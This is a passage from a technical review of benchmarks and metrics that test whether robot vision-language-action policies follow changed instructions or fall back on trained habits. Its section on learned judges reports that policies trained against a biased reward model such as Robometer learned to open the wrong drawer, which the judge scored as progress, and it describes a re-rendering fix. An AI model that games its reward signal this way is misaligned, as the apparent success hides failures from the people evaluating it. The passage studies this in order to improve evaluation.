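For A, this effect is 18/20 − 29/40 = 90% − 72.5%, or 17.5 points. For B, it is 3/20 − 0/40, or 15 points, and for C it is 4/20 − 0/40, or 20 points. A policy that ignores its instruction scores 0 on every task, and one that always does as asked scores 100. The instruction therefore has about the same small effect on all three tasks, even though the success rates of 90%, 15% and 20% suggest that the robot follows one request and disregards two.

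The instruction's measured effect cannot exceed the robot's skill at the task. If the robot could do B only three times in 20 even with no competing task, the effect for B could be at most 15 percentage points. The 15 episodes that ended in A show that a lack of skill at B is not the whole explanation, but the evaluator would still need to see the robot do B somewhere, for instance in a scene where B is the training task.

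Other papers use different baselines for this comparison. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* compares each swapped instruction with an empty one from the same starting states. One GR00T checkpoint completed the requested task in 92.0% of episodes with the swapped instruction and 3.0% with the empty one. *APT* compares how often the robot picks each object when the instruction names it and when the instruction doesn't specify a target. An instruction for another task is the safer baseline because an empty string can itself disrupt a policy.

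The table also doesn't show which starting states produced which result. If the evaluator ran all three instructions from the same 20 states, the robot could have obeyed all three in anywhere from zero to three of those states, and only the episode records would show how many.

### Which object did the gripper go for?

A robot that picks up the right object and then drops it has followed part of its instruction, but the success rate counts the episode as a failure. Fang and colleagues therefore report a grounding rate as well as a success rate in LIBERO-CF, their benchmark of alternative feasible instructions in LIBERO scenes. The grounding rate is the share of episodes in which the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, whether or not the robot finishes the task.

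They then score every episode against two tasks. "Faithful" scores use the instructed task, and "biased" scores use the task that the trainers demonstrated in the scene. Across the benchmark, π0.5 touched the instructed object in 30.8% of episodes and completed the instructed task in 13.2%. It touched the training task's object in 65.6% and completed the training task in 60.9%. So it completed the training task nearly every time it touched that task's object, but completed the instructed task less than half the time it touched the instructed object. It may be clumsier at tasks that nobody demonstrated in that scene, or some of its touches on the instructed object may have been accidental.

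On the suite with spatial instructions, π0 has a faithful grounding rate of 70.9% and a biased grounding rate of 37.1%. The two rates add up to 108%, so the gripper must have touched both objects in at least 8% of episodes. An arm that brushes the milk carton on its way to the soup tin counts as grounded if the instruction asked for milk.

*Veo-Act* (2026), a paper on combining robot policies with video-generation models, scores instruction following by whether the robot reaches the instructed target before any wrong object. An episode can count as a full success only if it passes this test, so the difference between the instruction-following and full-success scores is the share of episodes in which the robot reached the right object first but still failed. But the rule errs in the opposite direction from the grounding rate, because a robot fails if it reaches a wrong object in passing before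 the target, even if it then does everything the user wanted.

*Encoded but Not in Control* uses a measure called "Tend", which records a committed approach to an object or an attempt to manipulate it. Like Fang and colleagues, the researchers score both the object named in the changed instruction and the one named in the original, and report the results alongside task success. For the four policies tested on LIBERO-Object, the two Tend rates add up to between 97.8% and 99.5%, so the robot went for one of the two objects in almost every episode. The researchers also used the measure on physical robots in six scenes. However, someone has to decide when an approach becomes committed, and two evaluators may decide differently.

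Object-based measures identify the task only when each task has its own object. In a LIBERO-Goal scene, putting the bowl on the stove and putting it on the plate both begin with the same grasp, so an evaluator can't tell from contact with the bowl which instruction the robot is following. Goal predicates suit scenes like that, while contact or approach suits scenes where the robot has to choose among several objects.

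### Separating execution from target selection

Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, recommend that benchmarks measure two abilities separately: whether a robot can carry out a movement, and whether it applies that movement to the object in the instruction. They placed an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a large marker on a simulated table and gave instructions of the form "grasp the mug". The movement is the same for each request, and only the target changes. They report three measures:

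- Success: the robot holds the instructed object at the end of the episode.
- Grasp-anything: the robot grasped at least one object at some point, whichever it was.
- Reach: the gripper ends the episode within 5 cm of the instructed object.

They also made the objects' positions less and less predictable, from small regions like those in LIBERO to anywhere on the table. In a separate experiment, they trained SmolVLA with each object in three of five regions, then tested it with objects in the two regions where it had never seen them. The table gives SmolVLA's results as percentages of 100 episodes.

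| Placement of objects | Success | Grasp-anything | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own region, 4 × 6 cm | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Own region, 8 × 12 cm | 37 | 48 | 93 |
| Own region, 12 × 16 cm | 41 | 50 | 100 |
| Anywhere on the table | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Three regions per object, as in training | 44 | 57 | 100 |
| Regions new for that object | 0 | 31 | 2 |

With regions of 12 × 16 cm, SmolVLA succeeded in 41% of episodes, and the gripper always ended up beside the right object. Nearly all of its failures were failed grasps. When objects stood in regions that were new for them, the robot still grasped something in 31% of episodes, but it failed to select the right object: it never held the instructed object at the end and almost never finished near it. A benchmark that reported only success would show 41% and 0% without showing that the causes differ.

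Emukpere and colleagues conclude that failures in the harder settings come from target selection, not poor control. The results for held-out regions support this, but those for the fully random setting do not. In the random setting, SmolVLA grasped anything at all in only 12% of episodes. When the researchers left a single object on the table, so that there was nothing to select, success rose only from 2% to 15%, so the policy also has trouble grasping. The rise does show that having several objects lowers success further.

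The grasp-anything rate depends on the number of objects on the table as well as on the robot's skill. With objects placed at random, the rate was 4% with two objects and 12% with five. Emukpere and colleagues suggest that a badly aimed arm is more likely to hit something by chance when there are more objects to hit. Grasp-anything also does not record which object the robot grasped, so it cannot be used to fill in a table of instructed and performed tasks. Reach counts only the final moment, so a robot that grasps the mug, drops it and moves away gets no credit.

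### Choice and completion in ManipScope

In *MANIPSCOPE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) record more of what a robot did before it failed. They built 48 simulated scenes from the objects and skills of RoboTwin 2.0 and ran twelve policies 100 times in each. The policies trained on RoboTwin's original demonstrations and had never seen the new scenes. In some scenes, the robot must select an object by a property or a position, such as the smaller of two blocks or the block on a plate.

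Li and colleagues define selection in two ways. First contact is the first candidate object that the gripper, or a hammer it holds, presses with at least 0.1 newtons of force. Commitment is the first candidate that the robot moves by at least 5 cm. They compared both measures with task success in 315 episodes on nine tasks, using five policies and two general-purpose AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, that steered the arm through software commands. The table below shows the number of episodes in each cell.

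| First object selected | First contact, task completed | First contact, task failed | Commitment, task completed | Commitment, task failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right object | 110 | 50 | 99 | 39 |
| Wrong object | 21 | 71 | 6 | 52 |
| None recorded | 35 | 28 | 61 | 58 |

The share of correct selections that the robot went on to complete measures execution alone. When selection is judged by first contact, that share is 110 of 160, or 69%. In the other 50 episodes, 16% of the total, the robot touched the right object first and then failed. A success rate would count these episodes together with wrong choices.

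First contact can easily mislead. In 21 successful episodes, the robot touched the wrong object first, but in 15 of these it moved that object by less than 5 cm, so it had probably only brushed against it. Commitment ignores such touches, leaving only six successes recorded with the wrong object. But it also misses tasks that a robot can complete without moving anything, such as pressing a bell, so 61 successes have no recorded choice. Commitment works well on the six tasks that involve picking something up, where it was recorded in every successful episode.

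Some instructions specify two properties, and Li and colleagues score them separately as attribute correctness. When the instruction was "Raise the brown coffee box", a policy called Motus first touched a brown bar of soap, which matched the colour but not the category. On that task, 20 of 35 episodes began with the exact target, six with an object that matched only the colour and eight with one that matched only the category. Partial credit shows where an episode went wrong, but it is weak evidence that the robot used part of the instruction, because a robot that always reaches for the soap would earn credit for colour whenever the instruction mentioned brown.

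For the larger evaluation, Li and colleagues logged how far the target and the other candidates had moved by the end of each failed episode. There were 9,587 failures in the eleven scenes that involve picking one object out of several. The robot moved a wrong object by more than 5 cm in 84.6% of them, moved only the target in 3.0%, and moved nothing in 12.4%. Success was below 10% both in the scene with a block on a plate and in one with a block behind a can, but the robot moved only a wrong object in 71.8% of failures in the plate scene and moved nothing in 60.1% of failures in the can scene. The log does not record the order of events, so if both the target and another object moved, an evaluator cannot tell from it which one the robot went for first.

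The selection measures still don't show whether a correct choice came from the instruction. Success averaged 77.0% in the scene where the target is the smaller block and 1.2% in the one where it is the block on the plate. Li and colleagues found that the policies tend to take the smaller block whatever the instruction, and tend not to take the one on the plate. Because the kind of target is fixed in each scene, the success rate mostly reflects whether the policies already prefer that object. The same is true of task A in the invented table.

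To remove the coincidence, Li and colleagues took ten of the scenes and replayed each starting state once for each of the k candidate objects, changing only which one the instruction named. All-k correctness is the share of starting states in which the robot commits to the right object under all k instructions. For comparison, they calculated the score from picking a candidate at random in every episode. It is (1/k)^k on a given state, or 25% with two candidates and under 4% with three, and it averages 16% over the ten scenes. Ten of the policies got every instruction right on 39 of 1,000 states, or 3.9%.

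A score below chance shows that the policies have fixed habits, not that they are worse than a robot that ignores its instructions. A robot that takes the same object every time can never satisfy all k instructions, while one that chooses at random will occasionally do so. The policies moved the same object first under every instruction on 68% of states, compared with 33% expected from random choice. The score of a policy with strong preferences should therefore be compared with zero rather than with chance.

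Because all-k correctness is strict, an evaluator needs to know that the tasks are possible. Li and colleagues ran an agent built on GPT-6 from five states in each scene, and it followed every instruction from 44 of the 50 states. They also checked that the policies had the necessary skills. Nine of the ten policies included in the totals completed at least nine of the ten related training tasks in 70% or more of episodes. They excluded two more policies because the results would have shown little about language. One was a version of π0 that completed only 2 of 140 episodes on the related training tasks. The other, X-VLA, takes a task name as input, whereas the other policies take a sentence. It completed a block-ordering task in 28 of 30 episodes when given the name and 9 of 30 when given an ordinary instruction. Without this check, an evaluator would have mistaken the effect of the wrong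 input format for a failure to follow instructions.

In a smaller experiment, Motus succeeded in 40.0% of individual trials, but when it was given two instructions from the same layout, it followed both in only 1 of 40 pairs. π0.5 followed both in 29 of 40. Even this test does not show why a robot takes the wrong object. The robot may have disregarded the instruction or failed to see which block was blue.

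### Scoring without a simulator

The automatic measures above depend on a simulator that tracks the position of every object. On a physical robot, a person usually has to watch. They can see that the robot opened the wrong drawer, and can also recognise an unusual outcome that no predicate covers. Raters do better if they write down what the robot did before they see the instruction, because a rater who knows the request was for the milk may interpret an uncertain reach as an attempt to get it. They can then match their notes with the instructions and fill in the table.

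Watching episodes takes time, so some researchers now use learned judges, which are networks that take images of an episode and the written instruction and output a score for how well the robot did. Developers also use them as reward models, training a robot policy to get higher scores. To test instruction following, the judge has to detect when a robot successfully performs a different task from the one it was given.

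Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, tested this with a robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They call an episode a wrong-object failure if the robot fails the requested task and opens the upper drawer, which starts partly open, more than 20 mm further. A simulator supplied the true outcomes. One judge was Robometer, which takes eight frames of an episode and outputs the probability that the episode succeeded.

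Luo and colleagues used the AUROC to measure how well the scores separate successes from failures. This is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 against all failures but 0.539 against wrong-drawer failures alone. In a second study, with a different layout and a policy that had already trained on learned rewards, it was 0.813 against all failures and 0.372 against wrong-drawer failures, which means Robometer tended to score the wrong drawer above the right one.

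Both figures can hold at once because the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

AUROC(all failures) = λ × AUROC(wrong object) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(other failures)

The weight λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. In the first study, 14.1% of episodes were wrong-drawer failures and 68.7% were other failures, so λ is 14.1/82.8, or 0.17. Solving for the last term gives Robometer an AUROC of about 0.91 against other failures. A judge that could not tell the drawers apart but perfectly separated successes from other failures would still have an overall AUROC of 0.915. A judge's published accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it can score a swapped instruction, unless wrong-object episodes make up a large share of the test set.

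Robometer also provides a rule that declares success when the probability exceeds 0.6. On drawer episodes, the rule declared success in 89% of wrong-drawer failures and 73% of real successes. If those rates applied to the invented robot above, it would count about 13 successes in 20 when the instruction was "do A". For "do B", it would count between 15 and 16, although the robot really succeeded only three times. The robot would appear to follow the new instruction slightly better than the familiar one. The rates come from a single task and will differ elsewhere, but the example shows that a biased judge can reverse the result of a test.

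Training against such a judge makes the robot's behaviour worse in a way that the success rate does not show. Luo and colleagues trained a drawer policy to raise its Robometer score. Success rose by 10.2 points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. The same training with the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, which is within the margin of error. On a physical arm, the policy opened the wrong drawer and failed in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer, and 10.0% after training with the simulator's record. Success rose after both kinds of training.

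RoboReward-8B, a judge that rates episodes from 1 to 5, had a similar effect. Training against it raised success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6 points. Most failures in this task make little progress and get low scores, but opening the wrong drawer looks like progress and scores much higher. Training replaces low-scoring episodes with higher-scoring ones, and opening the wrong drawer is an easy way to score higher, so wrong-drawer failures can increase even if the judge ranks true successes highest.

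Luo and colleagues' definition of a wrong-object failure leaves out episodes in which the robot opened both the right drawer and the wrong one. When they counted every episode in which the wrong drawer opened, the rise under Robometer was 15.7 points, so nearly a third of the additional wrong-drawer openings occurred in episodes counted as successes. Li and colleagues report a related problem in two of their scenes, where the check accepts episodes in which the robot grasps a wrong object along with the right one.

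To address this, they rendered each episode again with every object that the instruction does not mention back in its original position, and had Robometer score the new frames. A robot then gets no reward for moving the wrong drawer. Training with this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points. The method needs a renderer that can put objects back, so an evaluator who has only camera footage of a real robot cannot use it.

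A judge can be tested in the same way as a policy, by keeping the video fixed and changing the instruction. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) includes such counterfactual instructions in a benchmark of learned judges that covers 15 simulated and 20 real tasks. It lists an earlier test by Hu and colleagues that substitutes the wrong object. The *RoboValue* results suggest that judges need not be blind to the instruction, since those trained to grade partial outcomes and individual steps of a task were good at telling what a robot had and had not done. But some judges that did well on this still failed to recognise when a robot had recovered from a mistake.

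Before relying on a judge, an evaluator can run a version of this test by having the judge score each video under every instruction that the scene allows. A usable judge should give its highest score to the instruction that matches the task the robot performed. A few dozen human-labeled videos are enough to identify a judge that scores a video the same under the middle-drawer and upper-drawer instructions.

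## What do policies do when asked for a different task in the same scene?

Researchers have to ask for a different task to test whether an instruction can override what the robot learned to do in a scene, because a blank instruction doesn't name another task. In most scenes, the robot still does the training task, which is the one demonstrated there. On Fang and colleagues' LIBERO-CF benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 0.4% of episodes and the training task in 78.6%.

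How to interpret such a failure depends on whether the robot was trained on the requested task. In the examples below, its training included demonstrations of "put the black bowl on the plate" in the same scene.

| Request | Example | If the robot does the training task | If the robot completes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned in another scene | "Open the middle drawer" | The scene outweighed a request that the policy learned elsewhere | The skill may not carry over to this scene |
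| Never demonstrated | "Put the ramekin on the plate" | The scene outweighed the request, or the policy has no learned movement for it | The policy may lack the skill, or may not connect the word with the object |
| Impossible | "Put the white bowl on the plate", with no white bowl present | The policy disregarded a word, or did the closest task it could | The robot may have been right to stop, or the odd wording may have disrupted it |

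LIBERO-Goal is an exception, and policies there often obey a request for another of its ten tasks.

### Requests learned in another scene

The cleanest way to ask for a different task is to change only the object the robot should pick up. *Encoded but Not in Control* does this in the ten LIBERO-Object scenes, each with six objects the robot could pick up. The researchers took an instruction such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" and replaced "ketchup" with each of the other five objects, which gave 50 new instructions across the ten scenes. The policies had learned to carry each of these objects to the basket in other layouts, so the new instructions required no new kind of movement.

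The researchers also ran the test on a physical robot, with six layouts of the same six objects. The table gives percentages of trials. "Went for" is the Tend measure, which counts trials with a committed approach.

| Policy | Setting | Went for original object | Went for requested object | Completed original task | Completed request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | LIBERO-Object | 86.5 | 13.0 | 69.5 | 11.5 |
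| GR00T N1.7 | LIBERO-Object | 96.5 | 1.3 | 90.9 | 0.5 |
| FastWAM | LIBERO-Object | 98.3 | 0.5 | 95.0 | 0.0 |
| LingBot-VA | LIBERO-Object | 96.3 | 1.8 | 84.4 | 1.3 |
| π0.5 | Physical robot | 80.8 | 10.8 | 74.2 | 5.8 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Physical robot | 94.2 | 4.2 | 90.8 | 3.3 |

The two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, followed their instructions even less often than π0.5, although they also learn to predict what happens next, which one might hope would tie the instructions more closely to the objects in view.

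In simulation, π0.5 went for the requested object in 13.0% of trials and completed the request in 11.5%, so it succeeded about 88% of the time once it had chosen the right object, compared with 80% for the original object. Poor grasping therefore explains very little of its failure in these scenes. The 88% may be inflated, since π0.5 may have gone for the requested objects that were easiest to reach. The other three policies chose the requested object too rarely for the same calculation to mean much.

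The percentages from the physical robot are all consistent with 120 trials per policy, or four for each of the 30 combinations of layout and new object. If there were 120 trials, π0.5 approached the requested object 13 times and picked it up seven times, while it picked up the original object 89 times. It therefore failed in about half of its approaches to the requested object, a higher rate than in simulation, although 13 approaches are too few for a reliable estimate.

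Fang and colleagues ran a smaller version of the test, with ten new requests in LIBERO-Object scenes and 50 trials of each. π0.5 completed the requested task in 5.8% of episodes and the training task in 66.8%, close to the figures above. OpenVLA-OFT never completed a requested task in this suite, and its gripper touched the training task's object in 99.6% of episodes.

A third group, Hou and Zhao (2026), got a much higher score for π0.5 in LIBERO-Object scenes. In *LangGap*, they wrote 22 new requests and gave the policy 20 attempts at each. It completed 166 of 440 attempts (37.7%). Part of the difference probably comes from which objects each group asked for, since success on Hou and Zhao's object swaps ranged from 0% to 80% across tasks. With that much variation, an average over ten or twenty hand-picked requests depends as much on the selection as on the policy. *Encoded but Not in Control*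 avoids this selection effect by asking for every object in every scene.

The groups may also have used different checkpoints. Hou and Zhao's π0 solved 48.3% of the original LIBERO tasks, while the one Fang and colleagues tested solved 94.2%. Hou and Zhao also tested π0-FAST, a version of π0, and SmolVLA, which solved 47.5% and 38.0% of the original tasks. On the new requests, π0, π0-FAST and SmolVLA scored 8.6%, 2.7% and 6.4%. A policy that fails half the tasks it trained on will fail most new ones too, so these three scores are poor evidence about language. Hou and Zhao's π0.5 solved 93.8% of the original tasks, so its failures on new ones are easier to interpret.

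### Requests that go beyond the demonstrations

Most requests in LIBERO-CF are further from the training data. Its CF-Spatial suite has 15 tasks in LIBERO-Spatial scenes that target objects that were only background in the demonstrations. CF-Object contains the ten object swaps described above. CF-Long has ten tasks with several steps and new targets, and CF-OOD has 15 tasks with objects absent from the LIBERO training data. Fang and colleagues ran 50 trials per task. Each cell below gives the percentage of episodes in which the robot completed the requested task, then the percentage in which it completed the training task.

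| Policy | CF-Spatial | CF-Object | CF-Long | CF-OOD | Average of suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1.1 / 80.7 | 0.0 / 97.6 | 0.2 / 54.4 | 0.1 / 81.7 | 0.4 / 78.6 |
| π0 | 34.4 / 19.1 | 0.0 / 45.0 | 1.1 / 63.1 | 2.7 / 52.9 | 9.6 / 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 24.4 / 56.9 | 5.8 / 66.8 | 15.8 / 50.4 | 6.9 / 69.6 | 13.2 / 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 3.2 / 58.9 | 0.0 / 50.2 | 47.6 / 9.1 | 4.4 / 38.8 | 13.8 / 39.3 |

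OpenVLA-OFT's 0.4% is about ten of roughly 2,500 episodes. OpenVLA-OFT's performance also dropped the least on LIBERO when Fang and colleagues removed the instruction, so both tests indicate that it relies most on the scene.

Policies did the requested task more often than the training task in two cases, π0 in CF-Spatial (34.4% against 19.1%) and X-VLA in CF-Long (47.6% against 9.1%). X-VLA has the best average of the four policies, but almost all of it comes from CF-Long. With the same weights, it completed the requested task in an average of 2.5% of episodes on the other three suites. Fang and colleagues describe X-VLA's failures as similar to those of the other policies, which is fair for those three suites but wrong for CF-Long.

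The two percentages in a cell rarely add up to 100 because the policies often completed neither task. On average, this happened in about a quarter of π0.5's episodes and nearly half of π0's and X-VLA's. So a changed instruction often affects these policies even when it does not produce the requested behaviour. Fang and colleagues saw the same effect when they mapped where π0.5 closed its gripper in 50 trials per instruction. With the training instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around the training task's object. With a new instruction, they spread over both that object and the requested one. With no instruction, they again centred mainly on the training task's object.

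### Which part of the request does the policy miss?

A request such as "put the bowl on the stove" specifies an object, an action and a destination, and a policy could respond to some of these and not others. Hou and Zhao sorted their 59 new tasks, set in scenes from three LIBERO suites, by which part of the original instruction each task changed. They checked in the simulator that the robot could physically do each one. π0.5 succeeded in 253 of 1,180 attempts, or 21.4%.

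| What changed | Scenes | Tasks | Requests completed by π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | LIBERO-Object | 22 | 166 of 440 |
| Object | LIBERO-Goal | 8 | 54 of 160 |
| Object, from the bowl to the ramekin or the cookie box | LIBERO-Spatial | 8 | 3 of 160 |
| Destination | LIBERO-Spatial (12), LIBERO-Goal (1) | 13 | 0 of 260 |
| Which of two identical bowls | LIBERO-Spatial | 5 | 11 of 100 |
| Action, from moving the bowl to opening a drawer | LIBERO-Spatial | 3 | 19 of 60 |

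A policy that always did the original task would complete none of these requests, so π0.5's 253 successes are evidence that the text has some effect on it. The successes are very uneven, and nine of the eleven successes at choosing between identical bowls came from a single task.

Hou and Zhao conclude that policies ignore the destination more than any other part of the instruction, and that π0.5 never redirects to a new one. Their table supports this less strongly than they suggest, because 12 of the 13 destination tasks are in LIBERO-Spatial scenes, where π0.5 succeeded in only 5.9% of attempts across all 28 tasks. Object swaps succeeded in 1.9% of attempts in those scenes, compared with 37.7% in LIBERO-Object scenes. Comparing "object" with "destination" tasks therefore largely compares suites.

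They also scored only the requested task, so zero successes in 260 attempts could mean that the robot put the bowl on the plate as usual or that it carried the bowl to the stove and dropped it. Zhou and colleagues' LIBERO-PRO has the same problem. Hou and Zhao summarise its result as fragility when the task changes, but a low score on a new task does not show whether the robot did the old one.

The drawer tasks are the exception within LIBERO-Spatial, accounting for 19 of the 33 requests that π0.5 completed in those scenes. In 20 attempts at each drawer, it opened the middle one 13 times, the top one six times and the bottom one never. In LIBERO-Goal, one task is to open the middle drawer and another begins with opening the top one, but none involves opening the bottom one. So π0.5 may have been transferring what it learned in LIBERO-Goal. With only one task per drawer, the pattern could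 also have come from how hard each drawer is to reach.

### Could the robot simply lack the skill?

A policy might respond correctly to the word "ramekin" and still be unable to pick one up because its training included no demonstrations of that. Its low score would then reflect a missing skill rather than a failure to understand the instruction.

The rate at which robots complete the training task is evidence that they don't fail the requested task only because they lack the skill. A robot that lacked only the skill would reach the requested object but mishandle it. In LIBERO-CF, OpenVLA-OFT's gripper touched the requested object in only 4.7% of episodes and the training task's object in 83.6%.

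But this does not settle the matter, because these policies have no separate step that identifies the requested task before choosing how to do it. In the factorisation that Fang and colleagues use, the text reweights movements that the scene already makes likely. If the policy did not learn any movement towards the ramekin from this starting image, the text has no such movement to reweight, and the policy performs the training task anyway. A missing skill can therefore produce the same behaviour as a habit, and telling them apart requires a test that removes the habit while leaving the skill unchanged.

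Fang and colleagues built such a test, CF-Focused. They removed the object that the training task uses from the CF-Spatial scenes and kept the new instructions. The table shows how often, in percent, the robot touched the requested object and how often it completed the request, before and after the removal.

| Policy | Touched requested object | Completed request |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8 → 31.9 | 1.1 → 14.4 |
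| π0 | 70.9 → 92.7 | 34.4 → 51.1 |
| π0.5 | 39.3 → 68.5 | 24.4 → 54.4 |
| Average | 39.0 → 64.4 | 20.0 → 40.0 |

π0.5 completed the requested tasks 24.4% of the time with the familiar object present and 54.4% of the time after it was removed. Removing an object cannot teach a policy anything, so the policies already had whatever skill they showed afterwards, and the object's presence caused the 30-point difference. The object also seems to interfere after the robot has touched the right thing. In episodes where π0.5 touched the requested object, it completed the task about 62% of the time with the familiar object present and about 79% of the time without it.

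The remaining failures may well come from missing skill. On the emptier table, π0 and π0.5 still failed half of their requests, and OpenVLA-OFT failed more than 85%. The objection therefore largely applies to OpenVLA-OFT in these scenes. The habit explains why it completed 1% of requests instead of 14%, but the 14% is low for some other reason.

CF-Focused is weaker evidence that the policies understood the request. With the most familiar object gone, a robot that ignored its instruction and reached for any remaining object would sometimes touch the right one. Removing an object also changes the picture, and an unfamiliar picture may weaken the learned association as a whole. An evaluator could check this by repeating the test with a blank instruction, or by asking for each of the remaining objects in turn. If the robot went for the same object every time, the higher scores would be little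 evidence that it used the instruction.

*Encoded but Not in Control* tested four policies that had learned to pick up every requested object in another layout, so a failure would not mean they had never learned to pick up the object. A skill learned in one layout may still fail in another. Emukpere and colleagues found that SmolVLA never ended up holding the right object when objects stood in regions where it had not seen them. But if the skill had failed to transfer, the arm would reach for the requested object and miss, whereas the four policies went directly to the original object and usually completed the original task.

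### Three tasks on one physical table

The most complete record of what a robot did instead of the requested task comes from tests on a physical arm. Fang and colleagues set up eight tabletop scenes with three possible tasks each and fine-tuned a version of π0.5 already trained on DROID, a large collection of real robot data. They used 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and one of each of the other two, so that one task dominated, as it does in most robot datasets. In one scene, the two other objects had no demonstrations. The team tried each instruction ten times with the objects placed at random and recorded which task the robot attempted and whether it succeeded.

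The table adds up the two less familiar requests in each scene, which makes 20 trials per row.

| Scene, with the dominant task first | Attempted the request | Completed it | Attempted the dominant task | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the Coke / Sprite / Fanta | 19 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Pick up the tape / mustard / Pringles | 14 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Pick up the middle / left / right cup | 5 | 4 | 15 | 0 |
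| Pick up the corn can on the table / on the plate / in the bowl | 13 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Stack the cups / put the cup on the plate / in the basket | 17 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Pick up the cup / Rubik's cube / basketball | 13 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Pour the Coke / Sprite / Fanta into the cup | 15 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Apple then banana on the tray / banana then apple / apple only | 8 | 7 | 12 | 0 |
| All scenes | 104 | 61 | 41 | 15 |

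The robot attempted the request in 65% of trials and completed it in 38%. This is much better than π0.5's results on LIBERO-CF and on the other group's physical robot, where the policy went for the requested object in 10.8% of trials. The studies differ in the robot data, the objects and the number of demonstrations, so the cause of the gap is uncertain. A single demonstration of a task may help a good deal, and so may the broader data used to train the policy beforehand.

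In both the drinks scene and the cups scene, the three objects have the same shape, so the robot needs the same grasp for each. When the instruction named a brand of drink, the robot went for the correct can in 19 of 20 trials. When the instruction named the left or the right cup, the robot took the middle one in 15 of 20 trials. It picked up the middle cup successfully every time, so poor grasping cannot explain the errors. Either the policy does not connect "left" with a place on the table, or the connection is too weak to override what it learned from 20 demonstrations of the middle cup.

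The scene with different destinations shows nearly the reverse. Asked to put the cup on the plate or in the basket instead of stacking it, the robot headed for the requested destination in 17 of 20 trials but succeeded in only four. Counting only successes would have hidden the difference between this scene and the cups, since the robot succeeded in four of 20 trials in each. The result also gives reason to doubt Hou and Zhao's suggestion that the destination is what policies generally ignore.

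Sometimes the robot chose a wrong task other than the dominant one. When asked for the Rubik's cube, it picked up the basketball three times, although it had no demonstrations of either in this scene. When asked for the corn can in the bowl, it went for the one on the plate in half of the trials and never for the familiar one on the table. These errors look more like confusion between two unfamiliar targets than a habit.

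The last scene tests whether the robot stops when it has done what the user asked. When told only to put the apple on the tray, the robot did so and then added the banana, as in the demonstrations, in eight of ten trials. When told to reverse the order, it kept the demonstrated order in four of ten. Fang and colleagues argue that vision shortcuts compound over longer tasks, partly because the robot picked the wrong drink more often when it had to pour (five trials out of 20) than when it only had to pick up the can (one). Chance could easily produce a difference that size. The apple trials support the argument better, because the robot added the banana only after finishing the requested task.

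### Scenes in which no object is the obvious one

All of these tests put the instruction in conflict with something the policy learned about the scene. Researchers can also design scenes that suggest no particular task. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InstructMove*, call such scenes "text-indispensable". Each scene must have at least two goals that the robot could physically achieve, only one of which matches the instruction.

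The benchmark's pick-and-place tasks come in four families:

- Category: one target among five objects of other kinds, for example "grasp the" followed by a description of the object.
- Attribute: one target and two objects of the same kind that differ in colour, size, shape or material.
- Spatial: two objects of the same kind and a reference object, with an instruction to take the one to the left of, behind or near the reference.
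- Pick and place: several objects and several destinations, where the instruction settles both.

Reaching for the wrong object here suggests that the policy could not use the words to find the target, or that it prefers some kinds of object whatever the layout. Unlike in LIBERO-CF, the error does not show a habit tied to a familiar scene, because training varies the scenes and targets and the test uses new layouts.

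Zhao and colleagues give half a point for reaching the requested object and half for lifting it. A policy that chose an object at random and always lifted it would average 17% in the category scenes, 33% in the attribute scenes and 50% in the spatial scenes. If the robot can reliably lift what it reaches, a score of 50% is therefore well above chance in the category scenes but no better than chance in the spatial ones. A robot that always reached the right object but never lifted it would also score 50%, so reporting the two halves separately is more informative.

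Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned π0, π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and Motus on 100 demonstrations per task and tested each on 100 new episodes. In the category and attribute families, π0.5 reached the requested object most often, and it did almost as well with kinds of object absent from the benchmark's training data. GR00T N1.7 came second at reaching the object but rarely lifted it, so its success rate alone would have made it look much worse at following instructions than it was. In the spatial family, π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and Motus reached the right object about equally often, and Zhao and colleagues identify spatial relations as a central bottleneck. Fang and colleagues' results with cups on a table also support this.

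π0.5's results on InstructMove sit awkwardly with its 13.0% on LIBERO-Object. The policy family is the same, and both tests ask it to pick one named object out of six. In LIBERO-Object, each layout came with one target during training, while in InstructMove the words were the only way to tell which object the demonstrator wanted. The comparison is loose, because the robots, the objects and the fine-tuning all differ, but it suggests that π0.5's failures in LIBERO-Object scenes are not a fixed limit of the network.

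### Requests that cannot be met

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, changed instructions so that the robot could not satisfy them. Their benchmark, ICBench, takes 30 tasks from LIBERO-Spatial, LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Goal and edits a few words of the instructions in one of four ways. It gives a false attribute to the object ("pick up the white bowl" when the only bowls are black), to the destination ("place it on the black plate"), or to both, or it replaces a position word with an impossible one ("put the wine bottle under the cabinet"). Each version gets 50 attempts per task.

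The score is the share of attempts in which the robot completed the original task, so lower is better. Averaged over all suites and edits, it was 90% for π0, 94% for π0.5 and 97% for OpenVLA-OFT, compared with 97% to 98% with normal instructions. Zhang and colleagues call this "linguistic blindness" and conclude that the policies frequently ignore language.

The results from LIBERO-Goal do not fit that conclusion. The table puts them next to Fang and colleagues' scores with no instruction at all.

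| Instruction in LIBERO-Goal | π0 | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.8 | 97.6 | 98.0 |
| False attribute for the object | 90.2 | 93.8 | 97.8 |
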